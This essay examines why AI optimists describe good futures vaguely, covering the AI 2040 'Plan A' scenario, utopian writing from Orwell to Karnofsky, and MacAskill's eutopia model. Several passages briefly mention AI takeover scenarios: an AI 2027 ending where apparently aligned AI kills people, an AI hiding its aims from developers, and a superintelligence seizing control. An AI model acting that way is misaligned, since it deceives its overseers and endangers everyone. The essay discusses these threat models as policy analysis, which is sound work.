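The same AIs would also take most office jobs. According to Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, the scenario has 60 million AI agents in 2033 that run continuously at 20 times human speed. That equals about five billion people working forty hours a week, more than the world's labour force. The American government responds with a "citizen's dividend", which Alexander says starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million a year in 2035.

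That is a 64-fold rise in two years, or a doubling every four months. The dividend rises so quickly because the plan ties it to the production of computing power. According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments limit how quickly companies can add computing power and robots, auction permits for the limited capacity, and pay out the proceeds as the dividend.

Suppose a robot does $100,000 of work a year and costs $20,000 a year to build and run. If companies could build unlimited robots, competition would push the price of that work towards $20,000. A limit keeps the work expensive, so a company might bid up to $80,000 a year for a permit, and the restrictions that make the plan safer also fund the dividend. But a 64-fold rise probably requires many new permits, and each one is worth less as the robots' work gets cheaper.

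*AI 2040* assumes that world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year, according to a footnote that a reader quotes under the AI Futures Project's launch post. At that rate the economy doubles every sixteen months. A car factory already produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, so this rate isn't physically absurd, but factories would have to build factories as quickly as they now build cars. To stop one country from outgrowing the other, the plan confines the fastest growth to special zones that all sides monitor. Alexander gives the example of America growing by 150% a year and China by 100%, which would increase the ratio of America's economy to China's ninefold in a decade.

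Even with this growth, the dividend looks too large. If output grew 70% a year from 2030, it would be about 14 times as high by 2035. If the American economy grew at the same rate from its present $31 trillion, it would reach about $440 trillion. Paying $1.6 million to each of 267 million adults would cost about $430 trillion, which leaves almost nothing for building more machines. The figures are consistent only if America grows faster than the rest of the world, most of the growth comes early in the decade, or the dividend and output are measured in different kinds of dollars.

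The kind of dollar could easily be the explanation, because Alexander says the amounts are adjusted for "extreme" deflation. Suppose a woman spends $10,000 a year on rent and $10,000 on manufactured goods, and the goods then fall in price by 99% while her rent stays the same. Her $10,000 now buys goods that used to cost $1 million, so her income at the old prices is $1.01 million, but she lives in the same flat. She is much better off, though not in the way most people would imagine on hearing that everyone will be a millionaire.

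Alexander describes daily life only in passing ("Probably there are flying cars"), but his account has enough detail to imagine the life of a former accountant in 2036. She has no job and doesn't need one. Her doctor can cure the disease that killed her father. The factories that support this way of life are in a zone far from her home. Before voting, she asks an AI forecaster with a good track record what each candidate's policies would do.

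She could have spent much the same day in 2029 in the race ending of *AI 2027*. People there also have cures for most diseases, a luxurious basic income, factories in special zones and a treaty between America and China. Some still go to the office and pretend to manage things. Alignment looks solved to most of them, but a few months later they are dead. So a pleasant daily life can't show people whether the plan is working. For that, they would have to rely on the inspectors and the researchers who test the AIs, which is why the authors put so much effort into them.

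### Scenario scrutiny

The team wrote Plan A as a story partly to test it. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* defines scenario scrutiny as trying to write a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better. If you can't, something is probably wrong with the proposal. For example, a plan might retrain office workers as electricians after AI takes their jobs. In the story, the AI researchers then work out how to build better robots that can do electricians' work too. The plan relied on an analogy with earlier machines, which couldn't also do the jobs people moved into.

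An early version of the team's plan had America and China agree to a pause before AI could outperform the best programmers. When the team wrote this out, they realised that much of the technology for checking the agreement didn't exist yet, so they added a crash programme to develop it.

A detailed scenario doesn't make a proposal good. The team compares a scenario to a builder's blueprint. A client should ask for one, but it doesn't prove that the builder deserves the contract. The team also warns that people tend to find an event more likely once they have imagined it in detail. A policy designed for one scenario may fail in all the others.

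*AI 2040* suggests why so few people write detailed stories about how a policy would play out. Everyone wants to claim that their favourite policy will have wonderful results, and a detailed story might reveal problems with it. Writing one about a rival's policy is a lot of work for little gain in an argument. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, adds that nobody has publicly worked through another plan in nearly as much depth.

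That is probably part of the explanation, but there are less cynical ones. Larsen notes that other plans stay abstract so that they can fit many possible futures, which is sensible if you don't know which one you will get. Detailed scenarios also take a long time to write. *AI 2040* took up most of the team's time for a year, and few people who write about AI policy can spend that long on one story.

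### What critics say

The most common-sense objection is that the scenario ignores political obstacles. A reader commenting on the launch post argues that American leaders would have to accept by 2028 that they are in a race to superintelligence, an idea most politicians find absurd. The same reader asks why the government wouldn't just take over the AI companies. The companies are unpopular, and a candidate who promised to seize them might easily beat one who promised inspections.

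Alexander admits that America is wise "by narrative fiat". The other countries have to act in their own interests, and he thinks China's would favour a deal because it is behind and would gain from an agreement that kept the two countries level. He expects a series of frightening AI incidents to change minds in Washington, and hopes that politicians in a crisis will adopt whatever plan is ready. Later, trustworthy AI forecasters would help voters and politicians see which policies work.

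This is a reasonable defence of writing the plan, but the team's earlier work shows how much the plan assumes. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, China offers large concessions in return for a pause, and the American president turns them down because America is winning. In the slowdown ending, diplomats consider several kinds of agreement in December 2027 and end up with none, mainly for political reasons. So when the team tried to predict what governments would do, it expected them to miss the chance that Plan A needs them to take. A commenter on the scenario scrutiny post also objects that an insult on television might change American policy more than any change in the country's interests.

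Critics also object that too much has to go right. The deal has to come before the race is over, the monitoring technology has to work, the inspectors have to find nearly all the chips, the treaty has to survive for eleven years, and researchers have to solve alignment. The team replies that every other plan is worse. They call theirs "the least bad plan we currently know of" and ask critics not to compare it with "some hazy but pleasant fantasy" in which nobody makes hard choices, although Alexander calls the middle of Plan A the team's "pleasant fantasy". They also treat the dates as provisional and would go slower or faster if the evidence called for it.

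They are right that a plan with a modest chance of success can still be the best available, but the case for Plan A depends about as much on what would happen if it failed halfway as on its chance of complete success. If the treaty collapsed in 2036, both countries would have vastly more chips and robots than in 2029, along with AI as good as the best human researchers, so the race could restart at a much higher speed. Both countries would also have several more years of alignment research. It is hard to say whether they would be in a better position than when they started.

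Even complete success can sound bleak, since the story ends with the kind of handover that Teslo wrote about. Alexander answers that people would hand over only the "sovereignty layer" of government, which includes control of nuclear weapons. Presidents and parliaments would still make policy, but an AI could refuse to help with a coup or to launch the missiles for no reason. The AIs could also take until 2100 to build a superintelligence if they needed that long to be sure it was safe.

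Most people would probably be glad if an AI refused to start an unprovoked nuclear war. Coups are a harder case, because somebody has to decide what counts as one. Suppose a president postpones an election during an epidemic, and half the country calls it an emergency measure and the other half a seizure of power. An AI that guards the constitution would have to take a side, so the sovereignty layer would include some of the most important political decisions.

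### Where the detail runs out

In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra calls Plan A the most comprehensive vision of how things could go really well even if alignment is very difficult and superintelligence is otherwise only a few years away. That seems right, since Plan A includes dates, institutions, a source of income, and answers to at least some of the ways people might cheat. It is more detailed on most of these points than the catastrophe in *AI 2027*, which shows that the same team can also describe a success in detail.

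The detail is uneven, though, and the headings on the team's website partly show where. Of its more than a dozen supplements, the ones on finding hidden chips and verifying the agreement are under "Plan A Policies", while the ones on the alignment roadmap, using AI to improve public judgement, and governing space are under "Speculative Analysis". The plan can't succeed without alignment. In Alexander's account, the AIs put tens of billions of years of work into the problem and produce something trustworthy, perhaps a new kind of AI that people can prove things about. He specifies the amount of effort, but that much effort doesn't guarantee that a solution exists.

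AI 2040 gives much less detail about what happens after 2040. Superintelligences settle whatever philosophical questions have answers, predict what they can, and help governments plan humanity's future in space. The team worked out some of the details, including what sort of auction should allocate galaxies, but moved them to an epilogue and a supplement because they might put off policymakers in Washington. A commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the EA Forum still suspected that much of the piece was too "out there" to persuade those policymakers.

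Most people won't read that far. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz expects them to reduce the plan to a few sentences that leave out the cures and the $1.6 million: slow AI down, make a deal with China, monitor the computers, threaten to destroy them, and expect everything to happen very fast all the same.

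## Why descriptions of good societies put readers off

The *AI 2040* team and Amodei both toned down their accounts of the future to avoid putting readers off. If readers dislike detailed accounts of good futures, writers have a reason to stay vague even when they have worked out the details.

In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, reports on his search for descriptions of good societies. Most of those in the main anthology were old and came from fiction, and he found them unappealing. He also went to the annual conference of the Society for Utopian Studies, where a common reason people gave for coming was that it was close by. The conference was very small and spent much of its time on dystopias.

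### Dull, homogeneous and alien

Karnofsky thinks detailed utopias put people off for three reasons. They sound dull because they leave out conflict, and people get much of their satisfaction and many of their friendships from dealing with difficulties. They sound homogeneous because a writer who describes one pleasant way of life seems to impose it on everybody. They sound alien because people value many things about their lives that they would struggle to name, and an invented world is bound to lack some of them.

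Karnofsky's main example is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's 1948 novel about a planned community. Its members work about four hours a day, choose where to work, and spend the rest of their time on things like music and tennis. He agrees that each of these sounds like an improvement for most people, but when he pictures the place, he sees fake smiles, half-hearted tennis and a vague pressure not to complain. With further details, such as the community raising its children together and disapproving of anyone saying thank you, the place seems worse to him and reminds him of *Brave New World*.

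A writer can avoid these problems by promising only freedom and choice, or by staying as abstract as Bostrom's letter. But readers can't picture freedom in general, so the promise doesn't move them. Karnofsky sees it as a paradox that readers dislike the futures they can picture but feel little about vaguer ones.

Readers' dislike of these descriptions explains some of the vagueness, but it excuses less of it than it seems to. Dullness, sameness and strangeness are all complaints about how people would live. They don't apply to the claim that a clinical trial would need 40 patients instead of 3,100, or to a calculation of what a land tax would raise. A writer worried about boring people can leave out how people spend their leisure and still explain who pays for it.

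### What the survey found

Karnofsky tested his impression by asking several hundred people, recruited online, to rate short descriptions of utopias on a five-point scale. He took some of the descriptions from existing works and wrote others himself. No description averaged as high as 4.

The best-scoring utopia in Karnofsky's survey let people do whatever they liked as long as they didn't interfere with anyone else, in a world where everyone could afford whatever they wanted. This surprised him, because his respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left. A utopia he had written around government scored very badly.

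The winning description also told respondents that everyone felt "happy, wealthy, and fulfilled", so some may have been rating the happiness rather than the freedom. Karnofsky tried a version without that assurance, and it still came third. But even that version implied that nobody was short of anything, and people may value freedom much more when they have the means to use it.

The low averages are harder to interpret. If 70% of respondents gave a world 5 and 30% gave it 1, it would average 3.8, although most people loved it. Respondents were also rating a paragraph, and a better-written one might have scored higher. Above all, the averages don't show that dullness, sameness or strangeness was the problem. Karnofsky inferred those reasons mostly from his own reactions to books.

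Single features scored much higher than whole societies. Karnofsky's *Visualizing Utopia* reports scores of at least 4.5 for a world where nobody goes hungry, one without violent conflict, and one without racial or gender discrimination. We should expect this if people reject a society because of one thing they dislike. If a utopia has seven features and each puts off a different 10% of readers, 70% of readers will object to something in it.

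Psychologists who surveyed people in Australia, China, the United Kingdom and the United States found that most favoured one of four kinds of ideal society: modern and green, primitivist, futurist or religious. The mix differed from country to country. So a writer who describes a high-tech future is describing a society that many readers don't consider ideal.

### Letting people choose

Karnofsky's remedy is to describe several futures, from conservative to radical, and let readers find a point between them that suits them. The most conservative is today's world without cancer, which hardly anyone would object to but which isn't very exciting. The most radical is a world where everyone always feels the greatest possible pleasure, which many people find horrible.

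One of the futures in between has much more ambitious art. Someone might live through fifty years of a fictional person's life, including a marriage that slowly falls apart, then walk into a bar just as a band plays a song that fits the moment perfectly. People would call the whole experience a "song". They would still compete, envy one another and argue about taste. In a slightly more radical version, they would have learned to suffer less from failure and jealousy. Karnofsky finds this version a little duller and stranger, as his theory predicts.

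His last option is a waiting room with four doors, each leading to one of these worlds. People choose a door, or add one of their own, and decide how they will reconsider their choice. For example, someone might remember the waiting room and be free to return at any time, or forget it and find themselves back there after ten years. Everyone lives roughly 520 years, long enough for about two tries of 60 to 70 years behind each of the four doors.

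The idea resembles one in the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick asked his readers to think of people as different as Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, the baseball player Yogi Berra and Moses, and doubted that any one society could be best for all of them. He proposed a framework in which people set up whatever communities they like. A community could be very strict with its members, but the state would protect their right to leave.

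Nozick gives a good reason for saying little about daily life, since the members of each community would decide it for themselves. But his argument makes the framework more important. A woman who wants to leave a strict community needs money and somewhere that will take her, and her children never chose to live there. The waiting room has a more extreme version of the same problem. Somebody has to run it, and a person who has chosen to forget it can't complain if the ten years pass and nobody brings them back.

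Karnofsky assumes as much wealth, technology and good policy as his futures need, and he doesn't expect anyone to build a utopia from a design. He thinks the world improves through many small decisions. He also thinks modern life would horrify someone from 300 years ago who saw it all at once, but that they might accept it if they lived through the changes one at a time. Such gradual acceptance is believable for the past three centuries, but in *AI 2040* people have about ten years to get used to changes at least as large.

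### Happiness by contrast

George Orwell, writing as John Freeman (1943) in the left-wing weekly *Tribune*, observed that happy societies make dreary reading. (Karnofsky dates the essay, *Can Socialists Be Happy?*, to 1948, but it appeared in December 1943 and mentions men dying in the Russian snow that Christmas.) He thought everyone would like to abolish the evils that H. G. Wells abolished in his utopias, such as war, dirt and overwork, but hardly anyone would want to live in the result. He found Jonathan Swift superb at attacking human beings, but thought the rational horses Swift invented as creatures to admire were dull. He also noted that Christian writers had described hell in frightening detail but fallen back on words like "bliss" for heaven.

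Orwell made an exception for Charles Dickens. The Cratchit family in *A Christmas Carol* seem happy at their Christmas dinner because, for once, they have enough to eat. Orwell concluded that people may be able to imagine happiness only as relief from something. He compared the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means not having toothache.

Orwell's observation is better evidence about writing than about living, because a life that is dull to read about may still be good to live. Few people would probably buy a novel about the contentment of the Swedish lottery winners, but the winners were still more satisfied many years after the draw, when the relief must have worn off.

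It also leaves writers a way to describe the early years of a good future. The former accountant of 2036 can remember the disease that killed her father, so her visit to the doctor has the contrast that Orwell wanted. Writers who begin with people alive today can therefore use Dickens's technique, at least for a generation. Her great-grandchildren will be harder to write about because they won't have such memories.

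Orwell also defended vagueness. He thought the real aim of socialism was human brotherhood, not happiness, and that trying to foresee in detail what would come afterwards "merely confuses the issue". He gave the example of a world at war, where people can want peace without being able to say exactly what it would be like. This is true, and it is a good reason to start working for peace, but the people who end a war still have to decide where the borders go and who disarms first.

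### Recipes for the cook-shops of the future

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels refused on principle to describe the socialist future. Marx said he didn't write "recipes" for the "cook-shops of the future". Earlier socialists had described the future they wanted in detail. Charles Fourier gave hour-by-hour work schedules for different members of his ideal community, Robert Owen set out divorce procedures with cooling-off periods, and Henri de Saint-Simon drafted membership rules for the council that would control the naval budget.

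In *On Marxian Utopophobia*, the political theorist David Leopold reconstructs three arguments for refusing to write blueprints of a good society and rejects them all. He considers only arguments against blueprints in general, because an objection to a particular one, such as that Fourier's schedule was silly, would be a reason to write a better one.

The first argument against blueprints is that they are undemocratic, because they take decisions away from the people who will have to live with them. Engels wrote that a new generation would settle relations between the sexes and wouldn't "care a damn" what his own generation thought. Leopold replies that a blueprint takes away people's freedom only if somebody forces them to follow it. He compares it to a guidebook, which may recommend going up the Eiffel Tower, but he dislikes heights and can stay on the ground.

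Another argument is that useful blueprints are impossible because they require knowledge of the future that nobody has. In 1881 a Dutch socialist, Ferdinand Domela Nieuwenhuis, asked Marx about a proposal to discuss what laws socialists should pass once in power. Marx compared the question to an equation that doesn't contain what you need to solve it. He added that nobody before 1789 had the least idea how the French bourgeoisie would put its demands into practice. Leopold accepts that no blueprint can be accurate. But people's plans for where they want to be in fifteen years are useful even though they revise them when a job comes up or someone dies. A description can also give people the will to carry on. In William Morris's novel *News from Nowhere*, a weary activist longs to see just one day of the future he is working for.

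Finally, Marx and Engels thought blueprints were unnecessary. They believed the new society was already growing inside capitalism and workers only had to deliver it, like midwives. Leopold points out that even if workers didn't have to design socialism, something did, and Marx and Engels never explained what.

All three arguments have counterparts among people who are hopeful about AI. Some would leave the big choices to later generations, and Vinge's wall is a version of the claim that nobody can know enough. Others hope that a superintelligence, once it exists, will work out what a good society looks like, which is the counterpart of the midwife. This is stronger than Marx's version, because a superintelligence could at least do the designing. But it would design according to whatever aims it had, so somebody would have to make some of the most important choices before it started.

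Leopold thinks it is dangerous to want to transform society while refusing to think about what should replace it, and he links some twentieth-century disasters to that refusal. Socialists are still arguing about this. In *Utopia and the socialist imagination*, McManus (2026) reviews a new book by David Albertson and Jason Blakely that defends utopian thinking against the charge that it is wishful. McManus praises the best utopians for offering "hope without guarantees".

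### Popper and the one per cent

The philosopher Karl Popper objected to the blueprints themselves. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he argued that rebuilding a whole society requires everyone to agree on the result, and that no rational method can produce such agreement, so the planners will end up using force. He added that the rebuilding will take so long that people's ideals may change before it is finished, which would make their sacrifices pointless. And if the planners change everything at once, they can't tell which change caused which problem.

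Popper objected to the size of utopian plans, not their detail. He approved of blueprints for single institutions, such as unemployment insurance or a court of arbitration, because people can try one, see what goes wrong and fix it. By his standard, a precise proposal for a citizen's dividend is better than a general promise to transform civilisation.

Popper and Leopold may both be right about the twentieth century. Revolutionaries could have been too sure of their goal and also given too little thought to how its institutions would work.

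Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, rejects utopia in *Protopia* (2026) because he thinks a world without problems would soon become boring and one person's utopia would be another's prison. He instead recommends a future that is 1% or 2% better each year, in which every invention solves some problems and creates new ones. Readers can picture this easily because next year looks much like this one. He concludes that "we don't need a singularity to have a better world".

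That gives us a direction but little idea of where we might end up. It also depends on the pace of change. If we treat Kelly's 1% as an annual growth rate, a century of it makes the world about 2.7 times as good. The economy in *AI 2040*, growing by 70% a year, would expand that much in less than two years. People who expect change that fast can't rely on having time to notice and correct a mistake, so Popper's argument gives them a reason either to slow the change down or to think harder beforehand.

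### Concrete and sublime

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides utopias into the concrete and the sublime. Concrete utopias describe recognisable lives, such as that of a friend of his who hopes to sit on a giant pile of pizza and play video games. Sublime ones emphasise how far the future would exceed our understanding. Carlsmith worries less that a concrete utopia will sound unappealing than that it will be too small. He borrows an example from Bostrom, in which apes considering whether to evolve into humans correctly list unlimited bananas as an advantage but miss nearly everything else they would gain.

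A sublime utopia avoids this mistake but easily loses all its content, as heaven does when described only as union with God. To avoid both problems, Carlsmith starts from the best moments people have had and imagines going much further in the same direction. He argues that such moments prove life can be at least that good, and that nothing suggests human brains are anywhere near the limit.

The method gives a sublime future some emotional content, but it extrapolates something that has no scale, as Kurzweil does when he applies his law to progress in general. It also doesn't address how people would live together, and someone's best moment might be their wedding or their victory over a hated rival. Carlsmith recognises that a real utopia would be a physical place with its own conflicts and ways of sharing resources. He thinks a wiser and safer species should work those out, and that our job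 is to make sure it gets the chance. That is a fair defence of vagueness about the distant future, but we still need a plan for giving that species its chance.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo took almost the opposite approach and listed dozens of ways in which life could improve, grouped under individual lives, relationships and humanity as a whole. He noticed that transhumanists mostly write about individual traits such as intelligence and lifespan, although most people say relationships give their lives meaning. So his list includes an end to loneliness, better childhoods, and friendships that last for astronomical lengths of time. He hesitated to publish it because it felt naive and didn't add up to a single story, but decided that a single story would be more likely to miss the point.

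Karnofsky's survey suggests that this should appeal to readers, since single features scored much better than whole societies. But people have to live with all the features at once, and a society can't easily give everyone complete freedom and also bind them together with shared customs. Ngo acknowledges this, and ends with a second list of changes he can't decide about, including the loss of privacy, the freedom to rewrite one's own mind, and the merging of several people into one. The second list may be more useful to anyone designing a society, because it shows where people will have to choose.

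Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, reported that the DeepMind Institute launched in September as a forum for Google, DeepMind and outside researchers. One of its first essays was *Principles for a New Utopianism* (Cave, 2026), by Stephen Cave, who directs a centre at Cambridge on the future of intelligence. Cave argues that avoiding an apocalypse isn't enough and that people also need visions of utopia. After reviewing the turmoil of the twentieth century, he proposes a pragmatic utopianism based on humility and hope.

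Cave wants AGI to help establish the conditions in which people can flourish, which leaves them room to decide how to live. Like Nozick's, this vision needs detail about those conditions rather than about the way of life. Jacobs and Imas's comparison of economic policies, written for the same institute, is an example of such detail.

### Experiments on imagining the future

Sushmita Shrikanth, Piotr Szpunar and Karl Szpunar (2018) tested how readily people think of good and bad futures. They asked North American participants to list as many future events as they could that excited or worried them, both for themselves and for their country. Participants listed more exciting events than worrying ones for their own future, but more worrying ones for their country's.

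This fits the complaint that people find it easier to imagine a society going wrong. But the task measures how easily examples come to mind, which may depend on what people have seen in the news. It also doesn't measure whether they would enjoy reading about a good society. When Deng, Putnam and colleagues later gave a similar task to people in the United States and China, the Americans showed the same pattern, but the Chinese participants were more positive about their country's future. Pessimism about the collective future therefore seems to depend at least partly on where people live.

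Julian Fernando and colleagues (2018) found that thinking about their ideal society made people more willing to criticise their actual society and try to change it. Another of their experiments suggested that this happens because people compare the two, a different use of the contrast Orwell described. But these participants imagined their own utopias, while Karnofsky's respondents read other people's, and it may be much easier to like a utopia you made up yourself.

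None of these experiments separates the kinds of detail that readers might dislike. Researchers could do that by giving three groups different versions of an essay such as Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*: the original, one that adds a full account of an ordinary day, and one that adds an explanation of who owns the machines and how people get an income. If readers disliked only the second version, their taste might explain why Altman says little about daily life beyond families and lakes, but not why Musk hasn't said who would pay for a universal high income.

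## Whether risks are easier to specify than benefits

Optimists might be vague even if readers loved utopias, because a good future could be harder to specify than a bad one. A writer can warn of disaster by describing a single failure, but to promise success they have to explain how everything important will go right.

### One unlocked window

If a plan must meet ten independent conditions, each 90% likely, it has about a 35% chance of meeting them all. If any single failure leads to disaster, the chance of disaster is about 65%, even though each failure is unlikely on its own.

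The conditions are rarely independent, though. Suppose all ten depend partly on whether governments are competent, and there is an 80% chance that they are. Each condition is 98% likely to hold if governments are competent and 58% likely if they aren't. Every condition is still 90% likely overall, but the chance that all ten hold rises to about 65%.

People can also repair failures. If each of ten independent conditions has a 90% chance of holding and people fix 70% of failures in time, each condition ends up 97% likely to hold, and the chance of meeting all ten is 74%. Repair gets harder as events speed up, and it is impossible after extinction.

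A detailed disaster story also needs many things to happen. The race ending of *AI 2027* depends on a 6–4 committee vote. If the story had ten such steps, each 90% likely, it would have a 35% chance of coming true. A pessimist could reply that many other stories end in disaster, but many also end well.

Which future is easier to describe therefore depends less on the probabilities than on how strong a claim the writer makes. A writer needs only one believable route to show that AI could cause a disaster, or that it could go well. But someone who thinks disaster is almost certain has to rule out every route to safety, just as the householder has to check every window. The comparison with the burglar is unfair to optimists only if critics ask them to prove that things will go well, and Teslo asked only for a clearer account of how they could.

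### Value as a product of many factors

The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse make a more ambitious argument in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). They call a future a "eutopia" if it has at least 90% of the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach, and "mostly-great" if it has at least half. They suggest that a future's value may be several factors multiplied together, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A world of happy, free clones would then have almost no value, because its diversity would be close to zero.

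In their simplest model, each factor is a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the value is

V = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄ × f₅

Each of the five factors averages 0.5, but their product averages 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. One future in a thousand scores above roughly 0.48. If that score is taken as the best feasible result, only about one future in sixty gets even half of it. If the factors were averaged instead of multiplied, a typical future would score 0.5.

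MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living without war on a restored Earth. They think it could still have a terrible flaw that its residents wouldn't notice. For example, it might treat conscious software as property or be far too small. If value rises in proportion to the resources people use well, an ideal society that filled only our galaxy would achieve one 20-billionth of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. They conclude that it is hard to describe in detail any future that would very probably achieve most of the available value.

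The model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* points out that humanity could spread suffering across the universe, but multiplying positive factors can't produce a negative value. The number of factors is also partly a matter of choice. If we split freedom into freedom of speech and freedom of movement and score them separately, the average value in the model halves, even though the future is the same. So the 3% figure means little, but one serious flaw could still plausibly ruin an otherwise good world.

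A narrow target may still be likely to be hit if people aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. This is encouraging, but the engineers succeeded by working out the details.

The target may also be much larger than MacAskill and Moorhouse think. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of their essay, describes a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. According to the summary, intuition strongly favours the guaranteed utopia, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think that intuition is mistaken. Most people would probably trust it, and anyone content with the common-sense utopia doesn't need a writer to specify the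 best use of 20 billion galaxies.

A reader of the summary doubted that anybody needs the answers yet, because if researchers solve alignment and well-intentioned people control the AI, there will be time to think about the ideal future afterwards. That may be true of what to do with the galaxies, but those people would have to decide within months who gets an income. MacAskill's argument is a good reason not to expect a detailed plan for the best possible future, but it doesn't justify being vague about the first few years.

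### Agreement about harms

People may find it easier to agree about what is bad than about what is best. Popper thought so, which is one reason he wanted reformers to fight the worst evils instead of pursuing an ideal. Karnofsky's survey fits this view, because every individual feature that scored better than his complete utopias was the absence of a harm, such as hunger.

People who write about risk don't have to persuade readers that extinction would be bad. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that the world should take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI signed it, and so did researchers who thought companies like his were moving too fast. They could agree on it partly because it didn't propose specific policies.

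People agree much less about harms short of extinction. Forethought lists what different moral views would consider the great catastrophe of today's world. Opponents of abortion would point to more than 70 million abortions a year, conservatives to falling marriage and birth rates, and cosmopolitans to preventable child deaths and limits on immigration. A voter who wants tighter borders would consider those limits good policy. People also disagree about the end of paid work, which Danaher wants to hasten and others dread.

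Hardly anyone opposes certain benefits, such as a cure for cancer. Amodei is far more specific about curing diseases than about sharing income, so how much detail a writer gives may depend more on whether people agree about the goal than on whether the subject is a benefit or a risk. But he also used to do research in biology, which could explain the difference just as well.

### What authors gain by being vague

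Someone who warns about AI usually wants people to give something up, such as profits or faster progress, so sceptics demand to know how the disaster would happen. A company leader who promises abundance asks for much less, and can lose support by explaining who would pay. A promise of "universal high income" offends nobody until it comes with a specific tax, such as 2.5% a year on land, which would offend landowners. Altman proposed that tax in 2021, before OpenAI had a famous product, and left it out of *The Gentle Singularity* in 2025. The omission fits this explanation, but he may have changed his mind about the tax.

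The law adds to this pressure. Companies that sell shares to the American public have to describe the main risks to their business, and investors can sue if the description is misleading. No law makes a company explain how the benefits of its technology would reach everybody else.

There is little direct evidence about incentives. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifesto-style texts. One is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could wipe out humanity, one is by the investor Marc Andreessen, and one is from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm AI does now. The paper examines what future each text describes, who wins and loses in it, and how much power people have to change course.

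MIRI argues that everyone loses if a superintelligence has the wrong aims, and that governments should jointly halt or strictly control its development. Andreessen expects technology to solve every material problem and trusts markets to share the gains. His heroes are the people who build things, and he sees regulators and sceptics as obstacles to them.

An investor who promises abundance and leaves the sharing to markets fits the incentive explanation. But DAIR, which has no AI product to sell, is also fairly general about the future it wants, in which communities help design technology and can refuse harmful systems. MIRI has incentives too, because it relies on donors who may give more when frightened. With only one text from each camp, the comparison can't separate the writers' interests from their beliefs. Manifestos also tend to be sweeping, whoever writes them.

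Companies can benefit from talking about catastrophe. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that companies promote talk of AGI to raise their value, and that a developer who warns of uncontrollable AI is certain to get attention, but they don't measure the size of this effect. Researchers could get better evidence by collecting statements the same executives make to investors, legislators and the public, then counting how often they name a mechanism, a date or somebody who would pay.

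### Vague warnings

All these explanations assume that risks are described in more detail than benefits. Bareis and colleagues give a good reason to doubt this. In September 2024 they searched two academic databases for work on existential risk from AI, then examined 81 peer-reviewed papers. Almost none discussed the material, economic or institutional conditions that an uncontrollable AI would need, such as access to chips and server farms. Most simply assumed that AI would keep getting more capable.

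Many of the papers contained precise numbers instead. One author argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and another proposed 5% as the minimum acceptable level of risk from AI. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make speculation look more scientific than it is. A probability can be useful, but readers can't learn from it who would do what, or in what order.

Bareis and colleagues left out books and blogs, where writers on AI risk do much of their most detailed work, and searched before *AI 2027* appeared. They also didn't review a similar set of hopeful papers, so they can't show whether writing about risks or benefits is vaguer. They do show that much of the academic literature on risk contains few worked-out scenarios.

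Grba similarly complains that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known book on the subject, describes how a superintelligent program might take over the world but doesn't explain how it would come to exist. This is a little unfair, since an early chapter compares several routes to superintelligence, including brain emulation. But none of them amounts to a design, and much of the book is about what would happen once superintelligence existed.

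### Details that may be dangerous to publish

Some writers may leave out details on purpose. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, considers it reasonable for sceptics to ask for detailed scenarios. When Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they didn't offer him a vague intuition. They could say which materials might sustain a chain reaction, and why. But Nielsen describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that make this harder for superintelligence:

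- If a person can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding that route doesn't take superhuman intelligence.
- A really convincing warning would probably lead people to prevent the disaster, so it would never come true.
- The most direct way to convince a sceptic is to describe a workable route to extinction, which sensible people hesitate to develop or share.

The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold the recipe for a pandemic, but a much weaker reason to leave out how an AI would hide its aims from its developers or get control of factories. *AI 2027* covers both without giving anyone a dangerous recipe. Secrecy also prevents readers from telling whether a writer has a frightening argument or none. A writer could show the dangerous part to a few trusted experts and let them report whether it holds up, though everyone else would then have to trust the experts.

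Optimists can also invoke the first paradox, because a benefit that we can already describe in detail may not need a superintelligence. The other two give them reasons to include detail. Publishing a convincing plan for sharing income makes it more likely that somebody will carry it out, and the details would not help anyone start a pandemic. If caution about publishing were the main influence on how much detail people give, hopeful accounts would be more detailed than accounts of risk.

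### Good futures written to order

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute offered $100,000 in prizes for descriptions of good futures, which is one way to test whether such futures are hard to describe. The institute is better known for its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models.

The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding Competition* required every entry to be set in 2045, in a world that wasn't a dystopia. In that world, AGI had existed for at least five years, and there had been no major wars or other global catastrophes. The United States, the European Union and China had kept an uneasy balance of power. According to *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, entrants had to write two short stories about a day in somebody's life and a timeline starting in 2022, with at least two events and one statistic for each year.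 They also answered questions about their world and made a creative work to go with it.

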